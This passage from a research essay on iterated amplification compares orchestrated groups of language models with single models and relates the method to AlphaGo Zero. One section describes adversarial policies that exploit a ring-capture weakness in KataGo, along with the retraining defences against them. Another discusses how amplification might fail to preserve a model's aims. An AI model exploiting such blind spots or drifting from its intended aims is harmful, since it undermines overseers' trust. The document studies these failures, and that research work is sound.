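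*Recursive Language Models* (2025) extends this kind of training to a model built for recursion, which works through a long input by calling language models on parts of it. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, on records of a 480-billion-parameter model working this way. The larger model often broke the rules of the procedure, and using a program to correct these mistakes in the records made the student much better. RLM-Qwen3-8B performed better than the same model without this training and ran the recursion more efficiently, but it had learned to carry out the slow process well, and its teacher was a far larger model.

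The two kinds of learning are not always separate. After training, DynaFlow's orchestrator also did better when it answered without tools or workers. Its accuracy on 688 questions rose from 71.5 to 77.2 per cent. Two thirds of the gain came from one set of multilingual mathematics problems, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell slightly. No training example had a final answer as its target, so the group's answers did not cause the improvement. The orchestrator may have picked up some of the stronger model's habits, because that model's reasoning was part of each example. It may also have become more reliable at finishing, since runs without a valid answer counted as wrong.

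### Whether the group beats a single copy

DynaFlow is an unusually direct check of whether the group beats a single copy, the second condition for a full test, because its orchestrator and workers were all the same model before training. When the untrained orchestrator had to delegate, accuracy fell on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and where the workers could search the web but the single model could not. Across the 488 questions in the other five benchmarks, accuracy works out at 81.4 per cent for the model alone and 73.6 per cent for the group. A student that learned from this group would probably have become worse.

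Training the orchestrator turned the loss into a gain, but most of that gain came from HotpotQA, where the group had web search. The trained orchestrator scored 88.1 per cent with workers and 77.2 without them. Excluding HotpotQA, the scores were 90.0 and 87.7. Distillation can't simply replace the search, because a model that has learned one city's nickname still has to look up another's.

ODSA raised accuracy by 0.6 to 18 points over a single call in all six combinations of three models and two benchmarks. It also cost 9 to 22 times as much, so Meng and Zhang compared it with simpler ways of spending the same money. One of these draws several independent answers, then uses a final call to read them and write a new one, without an orchestrator. This method gained 7.4 points on average, against 9.0 for ODSA. When the orchestrator no longer assigned approaches to its workers, accuracy rose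 by 7.3 points with one model, fell by 3.3 with another and stayed the same with the third. Each benchmark had only 50 questions, so small differences mean little, but most of the gain seems to come from having several attempts to compare.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found the same pattern across nine published studies. Multi-agent systems failed to beat repeated sampling or a baseline with matched resources in 74 per cent of 474 comparisons, and on average they were 4.2 percentage points behind. One of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a result. A debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time, which was better than a single run (67.0 per cent) but worse than a majority vote among five answers (74.7 per cent). Six of the nine studies set out to question multi-agent systems, so the 74 per cent describes this collection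 and not the field.

Discussion can also make answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the majority answer of three agents before and after they read each other's reasoning. With three copies of the weakest model, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 33.6 to 24.4 per cent. With three copies of the strongest, GPT-4o mini, accuracy barely changed. Agents often gave up correct answers to agree with the others. These models were small and are now old. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi observed something similar in a controlled experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Debates ended with every agent giving the same wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of questions, while five independent attempts all gave the same wrong answer on 2.4 per cent.

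A simple model in the same paper explains when debate lowers accuracy. Let c be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one during a round of debate, and e the chance that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards

p* = c / (c + e)

If c is 0.3 and e is 0.1, the threshold p* is 0.75. Agents that start at 60 per cent accuracy reach 66 per cent after one round of debate, while agents that start at 90 per cent drop to 84. In repeated distillation, training could raise the single copy's accuracy above the threshold, and the same debate that helped the first model would then lower its successor's accuracy. This calculation assumes that c and e stay constant, but they would probably change with the model.

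A more general argument against dividing work applies when every agent reads the same material. Passing a message on cannot add information about the answer that the material lacked. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, conclude that a single agent that uses its context perfectly should be more efficient for the same amount of reasoning, and in their experiments single agents matched or beat groups. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) adds that agents have to compress their reasoning into short messages, so more is lost with every layer of delegation. That is a problem for HCH, which has unlimited layers. But real models don't use their context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when a single agent loses track of its material or when the group can use more compute.

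On long tasks, *AgentRadio* (2026) reports the clearest gain from orchestration. Four agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each aware of the others' progress, scored 62.1 per cent at $19.45 per task. Taking the best of six independent runs with the same model cost $17.76 and scored 37.9 per cent. Simply dividing the work among the agents did about as well as the independent runs for less than a third of their price, so nearly all of the gain over those runs came from coordination. The four agents also beat a single agent running the newer Opus 4.8, which scored 57.2 per cent. Distillation would try to close this kind of gap. However, tasks this long raise a difficulty that the 2018 experiment avoided, because it may be impossible to produce the result of hours of coordinated work in one step.

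Amplification only requires the group to beat a single call, which a majority vote can also do. The comparison at equal compute matters because it shows what the student could learn. If all the gain comes from sampling, a model trained on the group's answers learns to give at once the answer it would have given most often, and another vote then adds little. Gains from dividing a task, or from coordination like AgentRadio's, have more room to continue, because a model that has learned to do larger pieces can take part in larger projects. The evidence for such gains is strongest on long tasks and weak on short questions with known answers, which are the easiest to use in a full test.

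### Why the step is missing

Skill-MAS gives two reasons for not training the orchestrator, and both also apply to the worker. The most capable models are often proprietary, so outside researchers can't change their weights, and training models with more than 100 billion parameters is extremely expensive. Collecting the data costs money too. Zhang notes that one run of a large multi-agent system can take minutes and hundreds of tool calls, and distillation needs thousands of runs.

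These obstacles are real, but they don't explain why the best candidates left out the step. ODSA used models with open weights. DynaFlow's developers fine-tuned the same model they used as a worker, on 2,257 examples and then on 712 selected ones, with a lightweight method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Training a copy on the group's final answers would have taken similar equipment. Li and colleagues explain that they kept the workers fixed to separate learning to coordinate from improvements in the workers, and so that others could use existing models without retraining. ODSA belongs to research on test-time scaling, which Meng and Zhang define as spending more computation on each answer instead of retraining the model. In both projects, the missing step was outside the researchers' question.

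The other likely reasons are conjecture. Reinforcement learning is an attractive alternative wherever somebody can check the answers, as in MAS-Loop, because it rewards correct work, while plain distillation also copies the group's mistakes. Some providers' terms of service restrict training on their models' outputs, which may deter developers who use those models. Developers who have seen a group do no better than a vote have little reason to pay to train a model on its answers.

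Few of these reasons apply to the large laboratories, which own their models' weights and can run orchestrated systems at scale. They could be training on the outputs without disclosing it. According to Zhang, the public material on Codex and Claude Code describes how the agents work together but does not disclose whether the companies train them to coordinate by reinforcement learning. It does not disclose whether they use distillation either. The claim that most orchestrators never train a model on their results therefore holds only for systems with published methods. A laboratory that trained each new model on the orchestrated work of the previous one would already be carrying out rounds of the cycle, but outsiders would see only that the new model was better.

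## AlphaZero and expert iteration: the cycle with an external check

Developers of programs that play board games have run the whole cycle many times and published the results. In 2017, two teams working independently each trained a network to imitate a slow search, used the improved network to guide the next search, and repeated the process. The rules of the game determined who had won, so these runs fail condition 3 for a full test, that there be no external check. They are still good evidence of what many rounds can achieve when a check is available.

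### Expert and apprentice

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a method called expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move from a position at once. The expert is a tree search that follows many possible continuations before choosing a move. It uses the apprentice's scores for possible moves to decide which continuations to follow. The paper applies the method to Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges.

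A round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supply a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how much it favours each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict these preferences from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches in the next round.

The first expert searched without a network, running 10,000 simulated games per move and finishing each one with random moves. After training on about 400,000 of its moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the expert without searching, so distillation had lost almost none of the expert's strength. A search guided by this apprentice beat the original search in 97 per cent of games. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but the guidance far more than made up for this, since doubling the simulations of the original search raised its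 win rate only to 56 per cent.

According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how close the next apprentice comes to that expert. These are roughly the gain *a* and the loss *d* in Nguyen's formula. In Hex the gain clearly exceeded the loss, since later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

The team also trained one network to predict only the expert's chosen move and another to predict the share of simulations that went to each move. Both failed to predict the expert's choice in about 47 per cent of positions, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.) The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on the decisions that matter. In the 2018 experiment, X saw only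 final answers. An orchestrated system could also pass on the share of workers that supported each answer, although we can't tell from a result in Hex whether this would help a language model.

### From visit counts to a new network

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which DeepMind later extended to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. A single network takes the position s and outputs a policy p and a value v. The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

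To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, N(s) is the total for all moves, and k sets the amount of exploration. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this value in the average of every move that led there. If a promising move allows a strong reply, its average falls and later simulations try other moves.

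The visit counts then become the policy target. Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The target π is 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05, so the network should learn to prefer the second move without searching. Meanwhile the program plays the game to its end against itself. The result z is +1 if the player to move in this position went on to win, and −1 if that player lost. The network trains on many such examples (s, π, z) to minimise

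l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player lost, this term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. The second term, summed over the moves, measures how poorly the network's probabilities match the visit counts. It is about 1.09 in the example and would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network reproduced the proportions exactly. The last term is a small penalty on large weights θ to discourage the network from memorising its examples.

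Silver and colleagues added two precautions. They mixed random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search could try any move. And every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by 100 games to 0.

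### How much of the search the network absorbs

A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. Taken literally, this gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the network with search.

The rating gap overstates what was lost in training. The search had five seconds per move in the rating games but took roughly 0.4 seconds in training, so the network was never trained to imitate the player that earned the higher rating. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) interprets it as a sign that a better policy network can't easily replace search.

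Some of the loss may come from the training method. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) also found that AlphaZero played considerably worse without search. It argues that search limits how strong the network becomes, because the network only has to be good enough for an average over many simulations to produce strong play. With a modified training method, the network played much better without search, and the network with search still played optimally in the games that the researchers tested.

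The network did learn a great deal. With a single pass, it reached a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. That version needed a search spread over 176 graphics processors.

The gap means that a cycle can settle on a model much weaker than the group that teaches it. When the network stops improving, *a* and *d* in Nguyen's formula are equal, but neither has to be zero. The search can still add a lot in every round, and training then loses all of it. An iterated amplification run could end the same way, with a student that has stopped improving and a group that still gives much better answers. Anyone who wanted those answers would have to keep running the group.

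A cycle can also stall because the search adds too little. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute and mostly return the move the network already ranked highest may produce many positions but little new information about good moves. The same would apply to an orchestrator whose ten workers return the answer a single copy would have given.

### Where the analogy holds

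The parts of the two methods match closely:

| Part of the cycle | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | The network's policy and value | X |
| Amplification | 1,600 simulations guided by the network | Copies of X answer subquestions, and a director combines the answers |
| Training target | Visit counts and the winner of the game | The group's final answer |
| Next round | The new network guides the search | The new X serves as worker |
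| Measure of success | The rules of Go | None outside the group |

The analogy requires the slow system to be better than the fast one. A Go search has a good chance of being better because it follows the rules exactly. If a tempting move loses a group of stones six moves later, the search can examine that later position, where the loss is easier to see. Improvement is still not guaranteed. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the value estimates must be accurate enough. They become accurate because the network trains on real results. When a language model delegates, a subquestion need not be easier to judge than the original question, and nobody tells the director whether the combined answer was right. Amplification failed for DynaFlow's untrained orchestrator, which did worse with workers than without them on five of six benchmarks.

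A better fast model must also make the next slow system better. In Go, a good policy narrows the search, and a good value estimate reduces how deep it has to go. Similarly, better workers give better replies to subquestions. But while even a very strong Go network still benefits from looking ahead, once a worker can do the whole task alone, dividing it may only introduce mistakes.

The greatest difference is in what corrects the errors. The second term of the loss function trains the network to match the visit counts from the program's own search, which is a form of distillation much like that in iterated amplification. The first term trains it to predict the winner. Without that term, the value output would never learn which positions win, and the search would average meaningless numbers except where a simulation reached the end of a game. Iterated amplification has no counterpart to the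 first term. It also has no equivalent of the 400-game match that a new network had to pass, although Anthony and colleagues did without such matches in Hex and found them unnecessary.

### Christiano's use of the analogy

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) was first published as a post on 19 October 2017, as soon as the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared. In it, Paul Christiano called the program a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy. He was more interested in the structure of the algorithm than in the program's strength. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward function, which may be only a proxy for what people want. AlphaGo Zero can instead be described as starting from a way to improve a policy and applying it until the policy stops changing. If developers could find a way to improve a policy while preserving its alignment, they could use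 the same algorithm to obtain a system that was both powerful and aligned.

Christiano did not think tree search was such a method. He wrote that a search for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a model "think longer" might, if the model was close enough to aligned at the start.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, even if both players move at random, so the network's predictions can be checked against a real result. A model that answers questions gets no such signal. Another commenter asked whether the smallest questions, which the model answers without further help, might provide the same check. They did in the 2018 experiment, but a language model usually answers even the smallest question from its own judgement, which may be wrong.

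Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He added that this had been part of the motivation for the 2018 experiment.

Alignment and capability are easy to confuse in Go because win rate seems to measure both, but a player can have one without the other. A weak player that tries to win but usually loses is aligned but not very capable. A capable but misaligned player would be very good at steering games towards something other than a win, such as a pleasing pattern of stones. A developer could build one by making the value network assign arbitrary ratings to positions and using tree search to steer towards the highest-rated ones.

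Something similar can briefly happen in AlphaGo Zero. If the network overrates a bad position, the search steers toward it. Games that pass through the position are then lost, and training lowers the network's estimate of it. On this view, search and self-play increase both alignment and capability, while retraining the policy reduces both a little because it copies the search imperfectly. The method works because the gain is larger than the loss. This suggests that iterated amplification doesn't need perfect distillation if the next amplification repairs whatever damage distillation does to alignment.

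But correcting the error in Go depends on the result of the finished game. A deeper search using the same false value would only reach the bad position more effectively. In iterated amplification, the director would have to detect the wrong aim, and if the director is a copy of the model, it might have the same aim.

### A ring that KataGo could not judge

Go programs also let us test what remains after many rounds of training with a perfect check. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's, training its policy on search results and its value estimates on which side won. Even without search, it was about as strong as a top-100 European player.

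In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then closed this loophole with a simple rule, trained another attacker and found a more serious weakness.

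In Go, a player captures connected stones by occupying every empty point next to them. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. The attacker had learned to exploit this one mistake without becoming good at Go, and it lost to human amateurs.

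A Go expert on the team learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the attacker's games, and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The weakness was not limited to one set of weights, since the attacker also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

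More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, explains that AlphaZero's search averages over the network's errors, which tend to cancel out across a large tree. This works when the network overrates some positions and underrates others. If the network makes a shared error, such as misjudging the ring in nearly every position the search examines, the average is wrong too.

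### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and they later added more. The training worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

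In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The table gives the results for ring-based attacks. The attackers differed in method and amount of training, so the rows don't form a trend.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
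| The same network | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained for longer | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained for longer still | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
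| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The nine rounds were an attempt to exhaust the possible attacks. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to beat that attacker in more than 95 per cent of games. A new attacker then trained against the hardened KataGo and found another version of the ring. The differences between versions were subtle to humans, who could defend against all of them about equally well, but what KataGo had learned about one version did not carry over smoothly to the next.

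The defence did make attacks harder. A separately trained attacker beat the final KataGo in 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Training the attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program, though finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

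Tseng and colleagues used the transformer program to test another possible cause of the weakness, the convolutional networks in earlier Go programs. These networks combine information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suspected that they learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. The transformer program learned only from its own games and had the same weakness, which leaves self-play training or deep learning in general as the likely cause. Tseng and colleagues lean towards self-play, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and reasoning is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

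If they are right, many rounds of training with a perfect check still left KataGo misjudging positions that self-play seldom reached. The rules always gave the correct winner, but a game's result can correct only the judgements that came up in that game. Neither study counted how often rings appeared in KataGo's ordinary games, so their rarity is an inference. The retraining supports it, since a small number of games from ring positions was enough to defeat the original attacker. The retraining also shows that rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the network learned too narrowly from the examples it got.

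Iterated amplification has the same difficulty with the questions its copies ask one another, and it has no rules to correct the answers, even to common questions. A held-back answer key might not reveal the problem. KataGo was superhuman in ordinary games, and players had used it for years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring. Experimenters who measure errors after each round would therefore need to search for questions the student gets wrong, as well as scoring it on a typical sample. They could train an attacker against each new student, or ask people who know the subject to look for its mistakes.

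## Training one model on the outputs of many

AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that its own network guided. A language model can learn from a group of language models in a similar way, and several teams have tried this since 2024, mostly for a single round. Their results depend considerably on which part of the group's work the student model learns to reproduce.

### Three training targets

Suppose a group has to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. One worker mistakes 95 minutes for an hour and 25 minutes, and answers 16:15. Another gets 16:25. A third compares the two attempts, finds the slip and settles on 16:25. Developers could train a model on any of three things:

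- the final answer, 16:25
- the reasoning that led to it, which turns 95 minutes into an hour and 35 minutes and adds them to 14:50
- the whole exchange, including the wrong attempt and the comparison, rewritten as one model's transcript

Training on final answers is distillation as in the 2018 experiment, with the loss −Σ log π(y | q) for a question q and an answer y. Adding the reasoning r or the whole exchange e changes the loss to one of these:

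L = −Σ log π(r, y | q)

L = −Σ log π(e, y | q)

A student model trained on final answers replies in a few tokens. One trained on the reasoning takes longer because it writes out its steps. Neither needs the orchestration. A student trained on whole exchanges plans, attempts, criticises and revises in a single transcript. This removes the need for separate workers, but the work is still divided into those roles.

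The choice also affects how much text later rounds generate. If ten workers write 200 words each, a student that reproduces the whole exchange writes about 2,000 words per question, and a group of ten such students would write 20,000. A student that gives only the final answer writes the same amount in every round. This is how the 2018 proposal was meant to compress the work of a million calls into one.

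### What final answers can teach

System 2 distillation, a method from 2024, takes its name from psychology, where System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking and System 1 is fast and automatic. A model first answers each question by a slow method, often in several calls. The developers then discard the intermediate text and train the same model to give the final answer at once, without using an answer key. The researchers tried this with Llama 2 70B Chat and four slow methods.

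Branch-Solve-Merge came closest to an orchestrator. It judges which of two chatbot answers is better. The model lists criteria that suit the user's question, scores both answers on each criterion in separate calls, and averages the scores. In one training example, a user asks why their coffee tastes watery. Answer A suggests several causes, while answer B asks how the user made the coffee. A scores 4 out of 5 on all five criteria. B scores 2 on four of them and 1 on the fifth. The averages are 4.0 and 1.8, so the verdict is A.

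The researchers filtered the verdicts by having the group judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite order, and dropping the pair if the winner changed. This removes verdicts that depend on position, but it leaves mistakes that the model makes in either order. In the coffee example, according to answer A, too fine a grind can make coffee watery. The usual cause is too coarse a grind, but the model praised the answer for its accuracy.

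The researchers tested the students on MT-bench, where human experts had also chosen between pairs of answers in eight categories. Averaging over the categories gives these rates of agreement with the experts:

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, judging directly | 58.4% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 66.2% |
| Student trained on the model's direct verdicts | 60.7% |
| Student trained on the group's assessments and verdicts | 69.3% |
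| Student trained on the group's verdicts alone | 72.2% |

The student trained on direct verdicts is the control that a full test needs. It improved by only about two points, so most of the other students' gain came from dividing the judgement into criteria, not from extra practice. Of those other students, the one that learned from verdicts alone did best, and it needs only about four tokens per judgement. Branch-Solve-Merge takes five to six times as much computation as an ordinary judgement. This one round meets the first four conditions for a full test. The researchers expected a continuous training loop to be worth exploring but didn't run one.

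On a simpler task, the control arm did much better. The model had to join the last letters of several words, turning "Edgar Bob" into "rb", for example. It was right 30.0 per cent of the time when it answered directly, and 44.5 per cent when it first restated the question in more detail, a method called Rephrase and Respond. After training on majority answers from eight rephrased attempts, it was right 98.0 per cent of the time when answering directly. The control arm, which was trained on majority answers without the rephrasing, reached 69.5 per cent. More than half of the gain therefore came from voting and further training.

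Even without the vote, the student trained on the rephrased answers reached 87.5 per cent accuracy, about twice its teacher's. Möhn's small experiment also produced a student more reliable than the system whose outputs it was trained on. This improvement is welcome, but it makes a student's score a poor guide to its teacher's quality.

Two other tests went well. On puzzles about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, the student scored 75.7 per cent, close to Rephrase and Respond's 77.2 and far above the original model's 56.1. System 2 Attention rewrites a question to remove irrelevant material and opinions that might sway the answer. A student trained on its answers resisted such opinions about as well as the slow method, even though the questions it saw still contained them.

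Chain-of-thought reasoning was the exception. The researchers had the model solve school mathematics problems step by step, then trained it on 7,461 questions with only the final answers, and the student did poorly. A word problem requires several calculations in a row, and a model that answers at once has to do them all before it writes anything. This is a more likely obstacle than errors in the training answers, only 56.8 per cent of which were correct, because the last-letter task suggests that a student can cope with an unreliable teacher. Deng and colleagues instead removed the intermediate steps gradually during training. This worked much better than removing them all at once, but the model still did worse than one that wrote out its steps.

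Deep Cogito's remark that distillation without chains of thought is not useful therefore seems right for calculations but wrong for judgements like those on MT-bench. In the 2018 experiment, X did learn to do long calculations in one step, but it built up to them one doubling at a time. The 2024 experiments stopped after a single round, so they can't show whether language models would progress the same way.

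### Larger teachers and checked answers

A student model that learns from reasoning can still write out its calculations. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning from debates in which five copies of a model answered each question, read one another's reasoning and revised their own over several rounds. They kept lines of reasoning that ended in the known correct answer, and prioritised those in which a copy had made a mistake and then corrected it. They did not train on final answers alone because students trained that way in a pilot study overfitted to the task and generalised poorly.

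They trained students in three ways. The simplest was to have the student imitate the successful reasoning. The second trained the student on up to three different routes to the same answer, which a strong model picked out of the debate. In the third, they trained a separate model to score individual steps, then used reinforcement learning to train the student to produce high-scoring steps.

On average, the students scored 4.8 per cent higher than before training, slightly behind the debate. They typically gained 4 to 6 per cent on the kind of question they had trained on and 1 to 3 per cent on others. Reinforcement learning gave the steadiest improvement.

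However, the debaters in the main experiments were copies of Qwen3-32B or Gemma3-27B, while the students had at most 8 billion parameters, so a student could have learned a good deal from one such model working alone. A comparison with self-distillation, in which the student trains on its own attempts, is more informative. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Luo and colleagues report a gain of 1.62 per cent from their reinforcement learning method and 0.99 per cent from self-distillation. The student could therefore have achieved about three fifths of the improvement without a group or a larger teacher.

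Some gains were smaller still. With teachers organised by a different scheme, AgentVerse, an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy on the same benchmark went from 88.17 per cent to between 88.12 and 88.53 per cent. Increasing the number of debaters from 5 to 20 helped this student slightly, but it didn't help a 0.6-billion-parameter student and sometimes made it worse. In iterated amplification, the student is as large as each worker, so it would have more capacity to learn what the group does.

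SMAGDi, a method from 2025, also starts from a debate among five models. It represents the debate as a graph, labels each step of reasoning as correct or incorrect, and trains a smaller model on the result. It therefore differs from a full test in the same two ways: its teacher is not made of copies of the student, and it checks against known answers.

*Chain-of-Agents* (2025), by the AI Agent Team of the phone maker OPPO, trains one model to reproduce the whole exchange between agents. The team recorded runs of OAgents, an existing multi-agent system, noting the active agent at each step, the state of the reasoning and the agent's output. They rewrote each successful run as a transcript of one model acting in turn as planner, searcher, programmer and checker. The teacher was a separate system, not a group of copies of the student.

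The team dropped runs with wrong answers and runs with fewer than five interactions. They gave extra weight to runs in which a checker gave the first answer low confidence and the system then found the right one. After this training, the team trained the model further with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers they could check.

The resulting 32-billion-parameter model solved 55.3 per cent of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, a record at the time for models of its kind. It used 84.6 per cent fewer tokens than traditional multi-agent systems because it cut out the messages between agents. It still plans, searches and checks its work on every new task.

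### Three models over three rounds

In Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, the trained students go back into the group, a step that the single-round studies leave out. It is probably the closest published experiment to several full rounds with language models. Three models answer a set of questions together, each of them trains on the group's responses, and the three trained models form the next group. In symbols:

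D(t) = {(q, C(q | M(t)))}

m(t+1) = Distill(m(t) | D(t))

M(t) is the set of models after t rounds, C is the way they combine their work, D(t) is the resulting training data, and m(t) is any one of the models. If M(t) consisted of copies of a single model, this would be the cycle of iterated amplification.

Each pool combined different models, though, rather than copies of one. One pool contained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained further in a different domain. Another contained three general-purpose models from different developers. The workers are the students, as the first condition for a full test requires, but each student also learns from two other workers with different knowledge.

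Feng and colleagues used four main ways to combine the models:

- A router chooses one model to answer each question.
- In a debate, the models revise their answers after reading the others', and one of them summarises the result.
- Logit fusion averages the probabilities that the models give to each possible next token.
- Merging combines the weights of the three models into a single new one.

Only the debate resembles an orchestrated group. Logit fusion needs models that tokenize text similarly, and merging needs models with similar architectures, so the general-purpose pool used only the router and the debate.

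The simplest training method used only the group's responses. A second method used equal parts of the group's responses, the strongest student's responses and the model's own. By default, the cycle ran for three rounds. Across 15 datasets, single models improved by an average of 8.0 per cent and groups by 14.9 per cent. Both figures appear to be relative gains, not percentage points. The pool of specialised models gained more than the general-purpose pool.

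### Whether the group caused the gain

On MMLU-redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, the specialised models initially averaged 65.57 per cent. Their debate scored 55.50, about ten points lower. After training on the debate's responses, the models averaged 68.20, but a second debate between them scored 60.50, still well below that average. Condition 2 requires the group to give better answers than its members, and it did not do so before or after training.

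On at least nine of the 15 datasets, the first debate did worse than the average model in the specialised pool, and on most of these datasets the models improved anyway. The quality of the teacher seems to have mattered little, as the scores on two mathematics benchmarks show. Before training, the single models averaged 61.87 per cent on TableMWP, whose questions are about tables of data, and 77.41 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The students in this comparison trained only on the group's responses.

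| How the models worked together | TableMWP: first group | TableMWP: students at the end | MATH: first group | MATH: students at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 63.20 | 72.27 | 74.93 | 81.76 |
| Debate | 42.50 | 72.53 | 81.28 | 81.97 |
| Logit fusion | 43.20 | 71.20 | 68.05 | 71.61 |
| Merging | 60.80 | 71.73 | 71.40 | 81.90 |

On TableMWP, the first groups were as much as 20 points apart, but their students finished within about 1.3 points of one another. On MATH, the router, the debate and the merged model started up to ten points apart, but their students finished with almost the same score. The students of logit fusion got worse at MATH, so a bad enough teacher can do harm. Apart from that case, it's hard to see these results as students absorbing the strengths of a group.

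These figures need some caution because the groups changed from round to round, so the first score does not describe everything the students learned from. Also, the debate's score of 42.50 on TableMWP cannot come from a single run, since the test had 125 questions worth 0.8 points each. It may be an average over several runs or come from a different sample. The MMLU-redux comparison does not have this problem.

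Another experiment combined models in three more elaborate ways, and the same pattern appeared where the groups outperformed single models. The single models averaged 58.93 per cent on TableMWP. Groups that used LLM Blender, which trains extra models to rank the responses and combine the best ones, scored 78.40. Their students scored 61.87. If we treat the whole run as one round in Nguyen's formula, amplification added 19.5 points and distillation lost 16.5 of them. A group with a graph-based router scored only 64.80, but its students scored 61.60, almost the same as the LLM Blender students.

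Several things other than the group's knowledge could have helped the students. Responses had a default limit of 512 tokens, so a model could raise its score by learning to reach an answer within that limit, or to state the answer in the format the scoring program expects. The specialised models may also have lost some general ability in their earlier training and recovered it in this training. All of this is conjecture, but each possibility would explain why very different teachers produced such similar students.

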